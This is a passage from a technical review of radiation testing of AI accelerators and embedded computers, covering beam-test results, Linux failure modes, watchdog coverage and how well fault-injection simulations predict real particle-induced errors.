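Casey and colleagues tested the Coral and the Intel stick for space missions, using heavy ions and protons of 60 to 200 MeV. Neither device latched up, even at the highest LETs tested, 57.3 MeV·cm²/mg for the Coral and 49.3 for the Intel stick. The Intel result is less certain because the ions may not have gone deep enough into the chip at the highest LET. Heavy ions at an LET of 57.3 left some bits in the Coral stuck even after a power cycle, while protons left no stuck bits. The researchers suspect damage in the memory that holds weights or inputs.

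Functional interrupts began at a much lower LET, between 0.5 and 1.96 for the Coral. The team used the heavy-ion results to predict that, in geostationary orbit during quiet solar conditions, the Coral would have 0.017 interrupts per day (one every two months) and the Intel stick 0.083 per day (one every 12 days). Protons would add about 2% to the Coral's rate and 4% to the Intel stick's. These interrupts include persistent wrong classifications as well as hangs, so some would also be silent.

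### NASA's tests of the SAKURA accelerators

SAKURA-I and SAKURA-II are accelerator cards from the Japanese company EdgeCortix. They use about 10 watts, several times as much as a Coral, and have 20 MB of memory on the main chip and 16 GB of DRAM beside it. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2024), in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test*, irradiated the first version with 200 MeV protons in January 2024 while it ran the object detector YOLOv5. The percentages in their report correspond to these numbers of runs:

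| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 17 | 13.5% |
| Passing errors, objects still correct | 67 | 53.2% |
| Passing errors, wrong objects | 1 | 0.8% |
| Persistent errors, objects still correct | 5 | 4.0% |
| Persistent errors, wrong objects | 3 | 2.4% |
| Functional interrupt | 33 | 26.2% |

In most runs, the confidence scores changed briefly and returned to normal at the next inference. Only one run produced temporary false detections, with the network labelling two birds as both "bird" and "hot dog". Persistent errors could be far worse, and in some runs the network reported many nonexistent objects with high confidence, in different places at each inference. Reloading the weights from the host did not help, and the card recovered only after the engineers power-cycled the host computer.

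The table does not show how often such errors would happen in orbit. The beam delivered up to a billion protons per square centimetre per second, and the report gives no cross sections. The collimated beam also missed the DRAM, from which the chip appears to reload its weights at the start of each inference. In orbit, particles would hit the DRAM too, and each reload would copy any corrupted weights to the chip.

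The second version followed in September 2025. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, removed the chip's lid and thinned the silicon to a tenth of a millimetre so that heavy ions could reach the circuits. The card survived ions with an LET of up to 40.9 without latch-up or permanent damage. Functional interrupts, mostly lost connections to the host, ended most runs. Their rate was nearly identical to SAKURA-I's in an earlier heavy-ion test. The engineers expected this because both versions use the same manufacturing technology. Some errors in the networks' outputs again persisted until a reboot.

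The report predicts fewer than one interrupt per mission in each of three environments:

| Environment | Mission length | Predicted interrupts, solar minimum | Recommended check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-polar orbit at 800 km | 7 years | 0.94 | at least weekly |
| Geostationary orbit | 5 years | 0.75 | at least daily |
| Space near the Moon | 1 year | 0.25 | every few days |

The checks are frequent because solar storms raise the rate sharply. On the worst day in geostationary orbit, the chance of an interrupt is about 3%.

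The prediction for the 800 km orbit is the least reliable. Protons account for almost all of the predicted rate, but the calculation relies on heavy-ion data. The heavy-ion contribution also looks too small, because it is about 4,000 times lower than in geostationary orbit, while the worst-week rates for the two orbits differ only by a factor of four.

EdgeCortix presented the results more favourably. *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience* (Cox, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the results validate "exceptional radiation resilience" in the most extreme environments. NASA's report partly supports this, since no ion destroyed the card, but it also warns that a spacecraft may need redundancy or planned resets to keep the accelerator available. Three of the report's six authors work for EdgeCortix, so it is not entirely independent of the company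 either.

All of the ChipIR tests of the Coral and both SAKURA tests took place at, or presumably near, room temperature. A chip in a hot enclosure may react differently, so the measured rates apply most directly to cool devices.

### A spiking processor

In a spiking neural network, neurons exchange brief pulses instead of ordinary numbers and do little work when nothing changes, which saves energy. Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, tested ODIN, an open-source spiking processor, at ChipIR. They built it on a flash-based FPGA, whose configuration neutrons rarely change, so most faults should occur in the processor's own data. They also triplicated the circuits for control and communication, so the test does not measure how often an unprotected system would hang.

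ODIN read handwritten digits with an initial accuracy of about 82%. In a little over seven hours of beam time without learning, the researchers found 492 flipped bits in the memory for the network's weights:

492 ÷ (1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm²) ≈ 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm².

At sea level, this corresponds to 54 FIT for the whole memory. The digit reader used only 10,240 of the 262,144 bits, so flips that could affect it would occur at about 2 FIT.

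Accuracy stayed stable in the short runs, which lasted about 20 minutes each, but collapsed suddenly in two of six longer runs. Each long run lasted about four and a half hours, with only about 14 flips expected among the bits in use. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that faults outside the weight memory caused the collapses.

ODIN can also keep learning while it works, which might let it repair damaged weights. The long runs could not test this because the team had no beam time left for a comparison without learning, so the evidence comes from simulations that flipped bits at the measured rate. Learning after every 20 hours of simulated exposure made little difference. With 120 hours between learning rounds, accuracy could still drop early, but later it tended to stay higher than without learning. The simulations flipped only weight bits, so they do not include whatever caused the sudden collapses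 seen in the beam tests.

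## Beam tests of complete embedded computers

A complete embedded computer has many more parts that radiation can disturb than an accelerator alone. These include the main processor, the DRAM that holds the weights, the storage, and the memory where the operating system, usually Linux, keeps its own data. When researchers exposed these parts to a beam while a network classified images, the computer stopped more often than the network misclassified one.

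### Seven interruptions and 39 birds

Memon and colleagues recorded both kinds of failure in a proton test published in September 2026. At a cyclotron in Kraków, they irradiated the board described at the start while it ran Linux on the processor cores and ResNet-20 on Tensil, an open-source accelerator, in the FPGA. They added no watchdog, no repair of the configuration memory and no second copy of the accelerator, to see how the unprotected system behaves.

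The program ran the network in blocks of 100 inferences, using ten test pictures. At the start of each block, it loaded the accelerator's design into the FPGA, tested 10 MB of the 2 GB of DRAM and measured the supply voltages and currents. The inferences then took about 2.3 seconds. Afterwards, the program measured the voltages and currents again and reloaded the FPGA and the weights. A new block began about every 40 seconds.

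The team launched 92 blocks, of which 83 finished. The service stopped seven times. Restarting the program was enough in two cases, and four others needed a reboot or a reset of the board. In the remaining case, the board repeatedly failed to boot until the operators switched off the beam and cycled the power. The beam alone may explain those failed boots, since at the measured rates a new failure would occur every 2 to 13 minutes and Linux takes about a minute to start.

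The other two events were wrong answers. In one block at 40 MeV, the network misclassified three pictures. In another, at 58 MeV, it classified the first 61 pictures correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The errors continued until the scheduled reload ended the block 0.9 seconds later.

The usual checks gave no sign of the 39 errors:

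| Check | Result | Why it missed the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linux program | still running | the accelerator returned an answer every time |
| Timing | one answer every 23–24 milliseconds, as usual | the accelerator still completed its instructions |
| Kernel log | no related message | the software that drives this accelerator runs outside the kernel and logs nothing there |
| Memory test | passed | it covered 0.5% of the DRAM and ran before the inferences |
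| Voltages and currents | normal | the program measured them only before and after the inferences |

The answers rule out two causes. The last correct answer was "dog", so the program was not repeatedly reading an old result. The ten scores were not all zero either, because the program would then have picked "airplane", the first class on its list. Memon and colleagues suggest three other possibilities: a corrupted constant, a stuck arithmetic circuit, or instructions that skipped some layers.

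A corrupted constant could easily have this effect. The last layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each class's score, whatever the picture. Tensil's 16-bit numbers have eight bits after the binary point, so flipping bit 14 of a small positive bias from 0 to 1 adds

2¹⁴ ÷ 2⁸ = 64

to that class's score in every inference, probably enough to win every time.

However, the next block failed to start, as did the block after the one with three wrong answers. If a single fault caused both the wrong answers and the failed start, it must have been somewhere the reload did not refresh. That would rule out all three suggestions, since the reload refreshes the constants, the instructions and the FPGA's circuits. The records do not show whether the wrong answers and the failed starts were connected.

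### Why the test cannot blame the DRAM

Memon and colleagues used two beam widths. The narrow beam covered mainly the processor chip, and the wide one also covered the DRAM and other parts of the board. All nine events occurred in the wide beam:

| Energy and beam | Interruptions | Cross section (10⁻¹⁰ cm²) | 95% interval (10⁻¹⁰ cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MeV, narrow | 0 | – | below 2.5 |
| 20 MeV, wide | 1 | 1.3 | 0.03 to 7.1 |
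| 40 MeV, narrow | 0 | – | below 2.6 |
| 40 MeV, wide | 2 | 6.9 | 0.84 to 25 |
| 58 MeV, wide | 4 | 4.7 | 1.3 to 12 |
| All wide-beam runs | 7 | 3.6 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The two output events give a wide-beam cross section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², with an interval from 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². The upper end is about 30 times the lower end, so the test shows that such errors occur but gives little information about how often.

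The true rate for a busy device may also be higher. The board spent only about 6% of its time on inferences, while the fluence includes the time between them. Records of the predicted classes remain for only 62 blocks, and most of the missing records are from the runs at 40 and 58 MeV, where the output errors occurred.

The DRAM is an obvious suspect because it has no ECC and was fully exposed only in the wide beam. At 20 MeV, the wide beam delivered 39.6% of the protons, and at 40 MeV it delivered 19.9%. If beam width made no difference, the chance that all three interruptions at these energies would fall in the wide beam is

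0.396 × 0.199 × 0.199 ≈ 0.016.

This seems to be good evidence that the DRAM was responsible, but the narrow-beam and wide-beam runs differed in other ways. The team did both narrow-beam runs first, so the board had already absorbed at least 86 gray (8,600 rad, measured as dose in water) when the wide-beam runs began. Some commercial parts begin to fail at such doses. The wide beam also hit clock and power circuits. The narrow beam was 25 millimetres across, wider than the 19-millimetre chip package, so it may have reached the edge of the DRAM too.

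The probability of 0.016 depends on how the interruptions are counted. Two of the three occurred within a few minutes of each other, and the records do not show clearly whether they were separate failures. Other ways of counting them give probabilities of up to 0.46.

A 2025 neutron test by Badia and others of an Nvidia Jetson, which Memon and colleagues cite, is better evidence that DRAM matters. With its main memory in the beam, the computer had output errors that persisted from one inference to the next.

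### Where Linux breaks

Kernel logs can provide some of the detail that beam width cannot. The kernel is the core of Linux, which allocates memory, manages files and controls devices through programs called drivers. In *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025) irradiated three small computers with protons of 20 to 58 MeV and traced 133 failures to the part of the kernel that first reported trouble. The computers ran a program that kept the processor, memory and storage busy, not a neural network.

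| Board | Main chip | Runs that failed | Cross section over all energies | Where failures first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W | 40 nm processor | 49 of 49 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | memory management 39%, drivers 39% |
| OrangeCrab | 40 nm FPGA with a RISC-V processor | 52 of 57 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | memory management 67% |
| NXP i.MX 8M Plus | 14 nm processor | 32 of 40 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | file system 56%, storage driver 34% |

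The paper gives the combined share of memory management and drivers on the 40-nanometre boards as 67 to 78%, but the 67% figure, from the OrangeCrab, covers memory management alone.

Memory management is vulnerable because the kernel finds its data by following chains of stored addresses without checking them. One crash on the Raspberry Pi was consistent with a single flipped bit, bit 48, in such an address. The kernel passed over the damaged entry several times without harm and crashed only when a program ended and the kernel followed the address to clear that program's memory.

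Drivers add to the risk because they can write to the kernel's memory. When NASA tested Linux with drivers loaded and unloaded, the system was significantly more reliable without them, but the number of loaded drivers made no clear difference (Obryan, 2024, *Compendium of NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's Recent Radiation Effects Test Results*). Removing a few unused drivers may therefore help less than expected.

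The i.MX board failed in a different way. Its root file system, which contains Linux itself, was on an eMMC, a flash storage chip with its own controller. Three times, the following happened:

1. The storage stopped responding and stayed "busy", even after the driver reset it.
2. The file system could no longer save its changes, so Linux switched it to read-only.
3. Programs began to crash, probably because Linux had loaded incomplete pieces of them from the storage.
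4. One of them was the first program that Linux starts, which manages all the others. It tried to save a crash report, could not write it, and paused for good.
5. A normal reboot needed files from the same storage, so the computer could not restart itself.

Only cutting the power ended the deadlock. This sequence was reconstructed from the logs. Memon and colleagues assume that a single particle started it, but they cannot exclude several independent hits within the same run.

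### Is the 14-nanometre chip ten times better?

The i.MX board's cross section was roughly a tenth of the 40-nanometre boards'. The Raspberry Pi's cross section was about 6 to 33 times the i.MX board's, depending on the energy. Smaller FinFET transistors collect less charge, so some improvement is plausible, but the test cannot show how much of the difference is due to them.

The Raspberry Pi's DRAM sits on top of its processor in the same package, so the beam passed through both. The paper is inconsistent about whether the i.MX's DRAM and eMMC were irradiated. Its hardware table lists both among the irradiated parts, but the text says they were outside the beam.

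Whether the memory and storage chips were in the beam affects how to interpret both of the paper's main findings. If the i.MX board's DRAM was outside the beam, the comparison with the Raspberry Pi is partly between a computer with exposed memory and one without. If the eMMC was outside too, the storage failures must have started in the 14-nanometre processor's own storage interface, and they would be poor evidence for the paper's suggestion that an older, less resistant storage chip determined the reliability of the whole board.

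The boards also differed in clock speed, memory type and, for the OrangeCrab, kernel version. The i.MX board tested crashed less often than the Raspberry Pi under the same kind of load, but this result does not justify expecting a tenfold improvement from any other 14-nanometre computer.

### Xilinx's deep-learning unit

In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) also counted tolerable corruption, which the Tensil test could not detect. In May 2021, they tested a larger chip from the same family as the one in the Tensil test at the ChipIR neutron beamline. The processor cores ran Linux, and the FPGA contained the Deep Learning Processing Unit, an accelerator design from the chip's maker, Xilinx (now part of AMD). The accelerator classified pictures with an 8-bit version of ResNet-50.

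| Outcome | Runs | Share | Rate at sea level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 2,964 | 49.5% | – |
| Tolerable corruption | 2,886 | 48.2% | 676 FIT |
| Critical corruption | 46 | 0.8% | 11 FIT |
| Crash or hang | 89 | 1.5% | 21 FIT |

Half of the runs went wrong because the team let faults build up by turning off a repair circuit they had added to the FPGA. The circuit can repair about 1,700 flipped configuration bits per minute, and the beam flipped only about eight per minute, so almost every classification would have run on an undamaged configuration if the circuit had been on.

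The 676 FIT of tolerable corruption probably overstates the number of separate faults. According to the paper, the board restarted after every error, but 2,932 restarts of 38 seconds each would take 31 hours, and the test lasted about three. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the same experiment, mentions restarts only after wrong classes and missing responses. One flipped configuration bit could therefore have altered the scores in many runs before anything cleared it.

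The two publications also differ on crashes. The first reports none in 5,896 runs. The second counts 5,985 runs, and the 89 extra runs are the ones that crashed. The later figures are more useful because a user would notice the crashes.

The measured error rate can depend heavily on how researchers count errors and whether they repair faults during the test. Memon and colleagues summarize a 2019 neutron test by Sabogal and others, in which a network on a smaller chip of the same family had 25 output errors and one hang in 75,527 runs. That test used ECC on the DRAM and continuous repair of part of the FPGA, and it counted a series of wrong outputs as one error. Its cross section for output errors works out to 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ cm², about 700 times lower than in the test of the Xilinx unit. The two tests also used different networks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from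 the protection.

At 40,000 feet, where the team assumes 500 times the sea-level flux, the unrepaired system would have an error or crash every four months on average. Ignoring tolerable corruption raises the average interval to 87 months, which is the relevant figure for an aircraft camera that only needs the correct class.

### What Linux adds

The same chip also ran ordinary software. Without an operating system, six simple programs completed 407,701 runs, of which 58 produced wrong results and none crashed. Under Linux, a routine from a weather model crashed in 5.1% of its runs, and a program that works out a camera's position crashed in 7.5%.

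The Linux runs were much longer, so cross sections are a fairer comparison. If a test records no events, the 95% upper limit is about three events divided by the fluence:

3 ÷ (6.12 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ cm².

Under Linux, the weather routine had a crash cross section of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² and the camera program had one of 1.03 × 10⁻⁹ cm². Per neutron, they crashed at least 6 and 21 times as often, respectively, as the simple programs. Linux may not be the only reason, because the weather and camera programs were also larger and used several processor cores at once.

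An older neutron test, which Santini and others published in 2016, supports the same conclusion. According to Memon and colleagues, running Linux on an embedded processor in that test raised the rate of functional interrupts without a similar change in silent corruption. This is probably because Linux fills memory with addresses and control data, where a wrong bit tends to stop the computer, while the program's own numbers are as exposed as before.

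ECC helped but did not prevent every crash. While the Xilinx unit was classifying images, Linux logged 390 upsets in the processor's caches and related memories. These memories are protected either by ECC or by parity bits, which can reveal an error but not correct it. Agiakatsikas and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to multi-bit errors in the caches and to bit flips in the FPGA's configuration.

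### Nvidia's Jetson boards

Several teams have tested Jetson boards for use in satellites. *Proton Testing of nVidia Jetson TX2* (Wyrwas, 2019) describes a NASA test with 200 MeV protons. The board ran arithmetic and graphics programs rather than a neural network. All 11 irradiated runs ended in a functional interrupt in under three minutes, and the board recovered only when the engineers cycled the power. Just two of the interrupts came with visible errors on the display.

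A second TX2 board failed permanently in its first run, after about 60 rad. That is far too little for accumulated dose to be a likely cause, so a single particle may have destroyed part of the board, or the board may already have been faulty. NASA was still investigating when it published the report.

The report gives an average cross section of 1.02 × 10⁻⁹ cm², but this figure averages the values from separate runs and so gives a ten-second run as much weight as a three-minute one. Dividing all events by the total fluence gives about half as much:

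11 ÷ (2.02 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm².

Later tests did run networks on the TX2, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. Heavy ions with an LET of 37 MeV·cm²/mg caused no latch-up at up to 80 °C. This result is useful for boards in hot enclosures, since latch-up occurs more easily as a chip warms.

Newer boards give researchers more information about where errors occur because their Arm processors record errors that the hardware detects. These records miss bit flips in circuits without error detection. A 2022 proton test of two Xavier boards used the records and found that the most sensitive parts of the processor were the cache tags, which identify the data held in each part of the cache. The graphics processor showed no errors. *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) reported the first errors in an embedded graphics processor.

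Total dose also sets a limit. Slater, Rutherford and colleagues found that the Orin AGX worked up to 19,000 rad (*Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson*, 2023). They expected regulators and memory to be sensitive even where the main chip is not, which is a reason to test the whole module. Sewtz and Lampariello list limits from about 16,000 rad for early Jetson Nano boards to more than 36,000 rad for the Orin NX (*Feasibility of a COTS GPU-Based On-board AI Platform for Robotic Space Missions*, 2025).

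These limits are well above the dose expected in a low orbit. Sewtz and Lampariello of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) simulated a year at an altitude of 500 km behind 10 millimetres of aluminium and obtained a dose of 184 rad. At that rate, a board would take about 87 years to reach even 16,000 rad.

### A network on a small RISC-V chip

GAP8, the low-power RISC-V chip, runs its programs without Linux. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that its digit-reading network had 3.2 times the average silent-corruption rate of the five programs they tested, but 54% fewer crashes and hangs than average. They attribute the higher corruption rate to the network keeping all eight worker cores busy with arithmetic, so that a disturbed calculation usually affects the result. They attribute the fewer crashes and hangs to the network needing little coordination between the cores, where a fault would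 tend to cause a hang.

The paper reports one failure per 2.2 × 10¹⁰ runs at sea level. Each run lasts 4.9 seconds, so this is about 33 FIT. Combined with the ratios above, this implies roughly 30 FIT of silent corruption and 4 FIT of crashes and hangs. Only 3.88% of the silent errors changed the digit, so the rate of misread digits would be about 1 FIT.

These figures come from a very small network on an older 55-nanometre chip. Gava (2023) also tested a convolutional network on Arm's Cortex-M4 and M7, two common microcontroller processors, while they were exposed to neutrons, to evaluate a way of making the program more robust.

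### What to expect in orbit

The next table gives a rough interruption rate for each board in the space station's orbit. Each rate is the board's proton cross section at the highest energy tested, multiplied by the fluence given earlier, 2.6 × 10⁸ protons per square centimetre per year.

| Board | Proton energy | Cross section | Interruptions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W | 58 MeV | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 0.74 |
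| Jetson TX2 | 200 MeV | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | 0.14 |
| Ultra96-V2 with Tensil | 58 MeV | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | 0.12 |
| i.MX 8M Plus | 58 MeV | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | 0.08 |

A single satellite with one of these boards might go a year or more without an interruption, but a thousand satellites with the Raspberry Pi would together have about two a day. The estimates leave out heavy ions and solar storms. The boards also ran different workloads, so small differences between their estimated rates mean little.

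Error counts from satellites would be the best check on these numbers, but operators rarely publish them. The 2025 Linux study notes that SpaceX reportedly runs tens of thousands of Linux computers in its Starlink satellites. It also cites NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which ran Linux on a commercial phone processor and completed 72 flights instead of the planned five. Those flights show that such a computer can last, but not how often it restarted or miscalculated.

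DLR plans to collect this kind of data on a small satellite due for launch in 2027. Sewtz and Lampariello describe how a Jetson on board will track a released object while the mission records radiation-induced faults. A second flight, planned for 2028, will use the Jetson to guide a robotic arm.

### What a watchdog sees and what it misses

A watchdog helps more when a larger share of serious failures are stops rather than wrong answers that arrive on time. The table compares five programs from the tests above. Its last column counts stops and critical corruption as serious failures and excludes tolerable corruption.

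| Program and hardware | Stops | Tolerable corruption | Critical corruption | Stops as a share of serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader on GAP8 | about 3.7 FIT | about 28.5 FIT | about 1.2 FIT | 76% |
| ResNet-50 on the Xilinx unit | 89 runs | 2,886 runs | 46 runs | 66% |
| ResNet-20 on Tensil | 7 events | not recorded | 2 events | 78% |
| Camera position under Linux | 133 runs | 51 runs | 0 runs | 100% |
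| Weather routine under Linux | 26 runs | 0 runs | 2 runs | 93% |

A watchdog would have detected between two-thirds and four-fifths of the serious failures in the three networks. These fractions are closer to each other than one would expect from such different chips, and the Tensil figure is based on only nine events. All three networks were classifiers, which tolerate most errors. With the object detector MobileDet on the Coral, a watchdog would not have detected most of the serious failures.

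A watchdog also has to keep working when the computer it monitors fails. On the i.MX board, a watchdog program stored on the failed eMMC might have crashed with everything else, and a reset without a power cut might not have restored the storage. DLR's design runs the watchdog on a separate, radiation-hardened processor, which can reset the Jetson and, if necessary, rewrite its storage from a protected copy.

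Restarting a program may not remove a fault, because it leaves the FPGA's configuration and much of the DRAM unchanged, so corrupted weights may survive. In the Tensil test, errors at one memory address continued even after a reboot, although ECC corrected each one. The cause was either a damaged cell or repeated bit flips at the same location.

On GAP8, a few runs with silently wrong outputs took noticeably longer or shorter than normal, presumably because the fault changed how many times a loop repeated. A watchdog with a narrow time window could catch those runs, but most runs with wrong outputs took about the usual time.

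All 39 "bird" answers from the Tensil board arrived on schedule. In a product that does not reload its accelerator every 40 seconds, the errors might have continued until someone noticed them or a check of the answers themselves, such as running a test picture with a known class, revealed the fault.

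## How well simulated faults match real ones

A particle beam is the most realistic test for radiation faults, but beam time is scarce and researchers see only the chip's output. After the Tensil board's 39 wrong "bird" answers, Memon and colleagues could not trace how the fault had spread because they had not saved intermediate values, checksums of the stored weights or a copy of the FPGA's configuration. Most researchers therefore use fault injection, in which they change bits in a simulation or a running program and observe the effects. They know which bit they changed and can repeat the experiment thousands of times.

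Simulating every possible fault is impractical. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that doing so for ResNet-20 alone would take more than 17 million simulations, or months of computing. Researchers therefore inject a random sample of faults. With 1,000 faults per component, the measured share of harmful faults should be within about four percentage points of the true share, at 99% confidence. That margin covers only sampling error. It doesn't measure how closely the injected faults resemble real ones, which depends largely on where researchers inject them.

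### Five levels of detail

The typical times in this table, except the last, come from Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Error Effects on Arm Microprocessors*.

| Level | What researchers can alter | What they cannot reach | Typical time for a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | weights and activations in software such as PyTorch | everything specific to the chip | hours |
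| Instruction | registers and results of machine instructions | schedulers, hidden registers, interfaces | days |
| Microarchitecture | caches, register files and buffers in a model of the processor | most logic, and any part missing from the model | days to weeks |
| Register transfer | every storage element, at any clock cycle | voltage pulses inside the logic | years |
| Gate | individual gates and wires as well | the particle strike itself | longer still |

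Framework-level injection needs no hardware, so developers can use it before they have chosen a chip. Instruction-level tools can run on a real graphics processor, which makes them fast enough for large networks, according to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026). The two lowest levels of injection require the circuit design, which makers of commercial chips rarely publish.

Simulating faults at register-transfer or gate level is also very slow. One estimate is that register-transfer-level fault simulation of a single matrix-multiplication setup on a GPU would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years, of computing. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) reports injecting 100,000 faults at gate level into a neural accelerator for satellites, but only while it ran unusually small layers.

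Tonetto and colleagues avoided much of this simulation time for systolic arrays. Their tool runs the network in PyTorch and simulates the circuit only for the small block of the calculation that contains the fault. It simulates the array without the rest of the chip. Simulating the entire first layer of ResNet-50 took 5.9 seconds with an 8 × 8 array alone, compared with 76 minutes with the whole chip. Complete injection campaigns took 6% longer on average than campaigns that altered values in software. The tool covers faults in the array but not in the memories around it.

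### From flipped bits to a failure rate

To turn injection results into a failure rate, researchers combine them with a raw upset rate, as in the Eyeriss study described earlier. The link between the two is the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF). Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, define it as the probability that a transient fault in a hardware structure, such as a cache, causes an error visible to the program. It depends on the program as well as the chip. Researchers estimate it by dividing the number of harmful faults by the number injected, and then calculate for each structure:

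FIT = upset rate per bit × number of bits × AVF.

The sum over all structures is the predicted rate for the chip. The Arm Cortex-A9, an embedded processor that Bodmann and colleagues studied, can serve as an example. They filled its cache with a known pattern, put it in a neutron beam and counted flipped bits, which gave 2.59 × 10⁻⁵ FIT per bit at sea level. The probability that a flip causes silent corruption was about 30% in the 32-kilobyte data cache and 15% in the 512-kilobyte second-level cache:

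262,144 bits × 2.59 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.30 ≈ 2 FIT

4,194,304 bits × 2.59 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.15 ≈ 16 FIT.

These two caches alone should cause about 18 FIT of silent corruption. In beam tests, the processor averaged 26.8 FIT without an operating system and 40.7 FIT under Linux.

### Two Arm processors, simulated and irradiated

Bodmann and colleagues compared simulated faults with real ones, program by program, for the Cortex-A9 and the simpler Cortex-A5. They injected 176,000 single bit flips into models of the two processors and ran the same programs at ChipIR for 1,600 hours. None of the four programs was a neural network, but one multiplied matrices.

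| Processor | Silent corruption | Program crashes | Linux crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A5 | 3.7 times too high to 4.3 times too low | 1.1 to 6.6 times too high | 1.2 times too high to 4.7 times too low |
| Cortex-A9 | 39 times too high to 9.5 times too low | 12 to 244 times too low | 10 to 62 times too low |

The table shows that 10 of 14 predictions for silent corruption were within a factor of five of the beam results. The two worst were both for matrix multiplication on the A9, the combination closest to a neural network. The team suggests that the beam recorded too few errors there, but this cannot explain a 39-fold gap. At the flux and test time they report, the measured 0.6 FIT would correspond to almost 60 errors. Even at the lower total exposure given elsewhere in the paper, it would correspond to about six, which leaves the rate uncertain by only a factor of two or three.

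The A9's crashes are easier to explain because its chip also holds a second core, an FPGA and many interfaces, whereas the A5 chip contains little besides the processor. The team used neither the second core nor the FPGA, but neutrons still hit them and the circuits connecting them. The simulation included only the processor, so the simulated crash rate is at best a lower limit for the whole chip.

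*Impact of Cores Integration and Operating System on ARM Processors Reliability* (Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, used more than 200,000 injected faults and three programs. It reports an average gap of less than 1.2-fold for silent corruption, and of two to almost three orders of magnitude for crashes on the A9. The silent corruption figure looks better than the individual results in the later version, probably because predictions that are too high and too low partly cancel in an average.

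### Predicting GPU errors from their arithmetic units

Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, tried a similar prediction for two generations of large Nvidia graphics processors, Kepler and Volta. They irradiated small programs that repeat a single operation, such as an addition, to measure the error rate of each type of arithmetic unit. Injection then supplied the AVF, and a profiling tool showed how busy each program kept the chip:

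predicted FIT = chip activity × sum of (share of instructions × unit's error rate × AVF) + memory errors.

The sum has one term for each type of instruction. With ECC on, the team set the memory errors to zero.

Most predictions of silent corruption were again within a factor of five, and 25 of 38 were too low. The gap can be unpredictable even between two versions of the same object detector, YOLO. On Kepler without ECC, the beam produced 12 times as many silent errors as predicted for YOLOv2, but only a seventh as many as predicted for YOLOv3. *Understanding and Improving GPUs' Reliability Combining Beam Experiments with Fault Simulation*, a later summary by Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, reports average gaps of 5- to 11-fold, counting both overestimates and underestimates. Some averages in the 2021 paper are much smaller because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

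The crash predictions were far too low. On Kepler, the beam caused 120 times as many crashes as predicted with ECC off and 629 times as many with ECC on. On Volta, it caused 60 times as many with ECC off and 46,700 times as many with ECC on.

Instruction-level tools can change the result of an addition, but this rarely reproduces crashes, which mostly start in places these tools cannot reach. In *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2022) used the GPU's error messages to trace crashes and found that invalid memory addresses and faults in interfaces were among the most common causes. ECC also causes crashes, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits that it cannot repair.

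The results also depend on the injection tool. On the same GPU, two tools that alter instructions in similar ways gave AVFs that differed by 18% on average and by a factor of 2.6 for one program. The team attributes much of the difference to the compilers, which turned the same source code into different instructions.

### One neutron, many wrong values

Most injection studies flip one random bit at a time. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) compares beam results with injection on the same kinds of GPU to see whether these flips reproduce the effects of neutrons.

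Under a neutron beam, most of the corrupted matrix multiplications had several wrong values, often in a rectangular block. A GPU runs threads, which are parallel copies of a program, in groups of 32, so a neutron that disturbs the circuit scheduling a group can corrupt 32 results at once. By contrast, injecting a single bit flip into an instruction's result always produced exactly one wrong value.

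The team therefore injected four kinds of fault into YOLOv3: a flipped bit, a random value in place of one result, random values in a whole group of threads, and zeros in a whole group. Random values were the most harmful. With 32-bit numbers, they caused critical corruption in 39% of cases when they replaced one result and in 50% when they replaced a whole group's.

In the beam, 21% of silent errors were critical with 16-bit numbers and 27% with 32-bit numbers. Simulating all four kinds of fault together gave similar shares, which were 3.5 and 8.7 times as high, respectively, as those from single bit flips alone. A developer who tested the detector only with single flips would have thought it much safer than it was.

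Two choices in the experiment make the close match less convincing. It injected 2,000 faults of each kind without measuring how often neutrons cause each kind. To save time, it also used only images that had already led to critical errors in the beam, which probably made the injected faults look more harmful. The results are strong evidence that single bit flips are too mild to represent real faults in this GPU, but weaker evidence that this mixture of faults is right.

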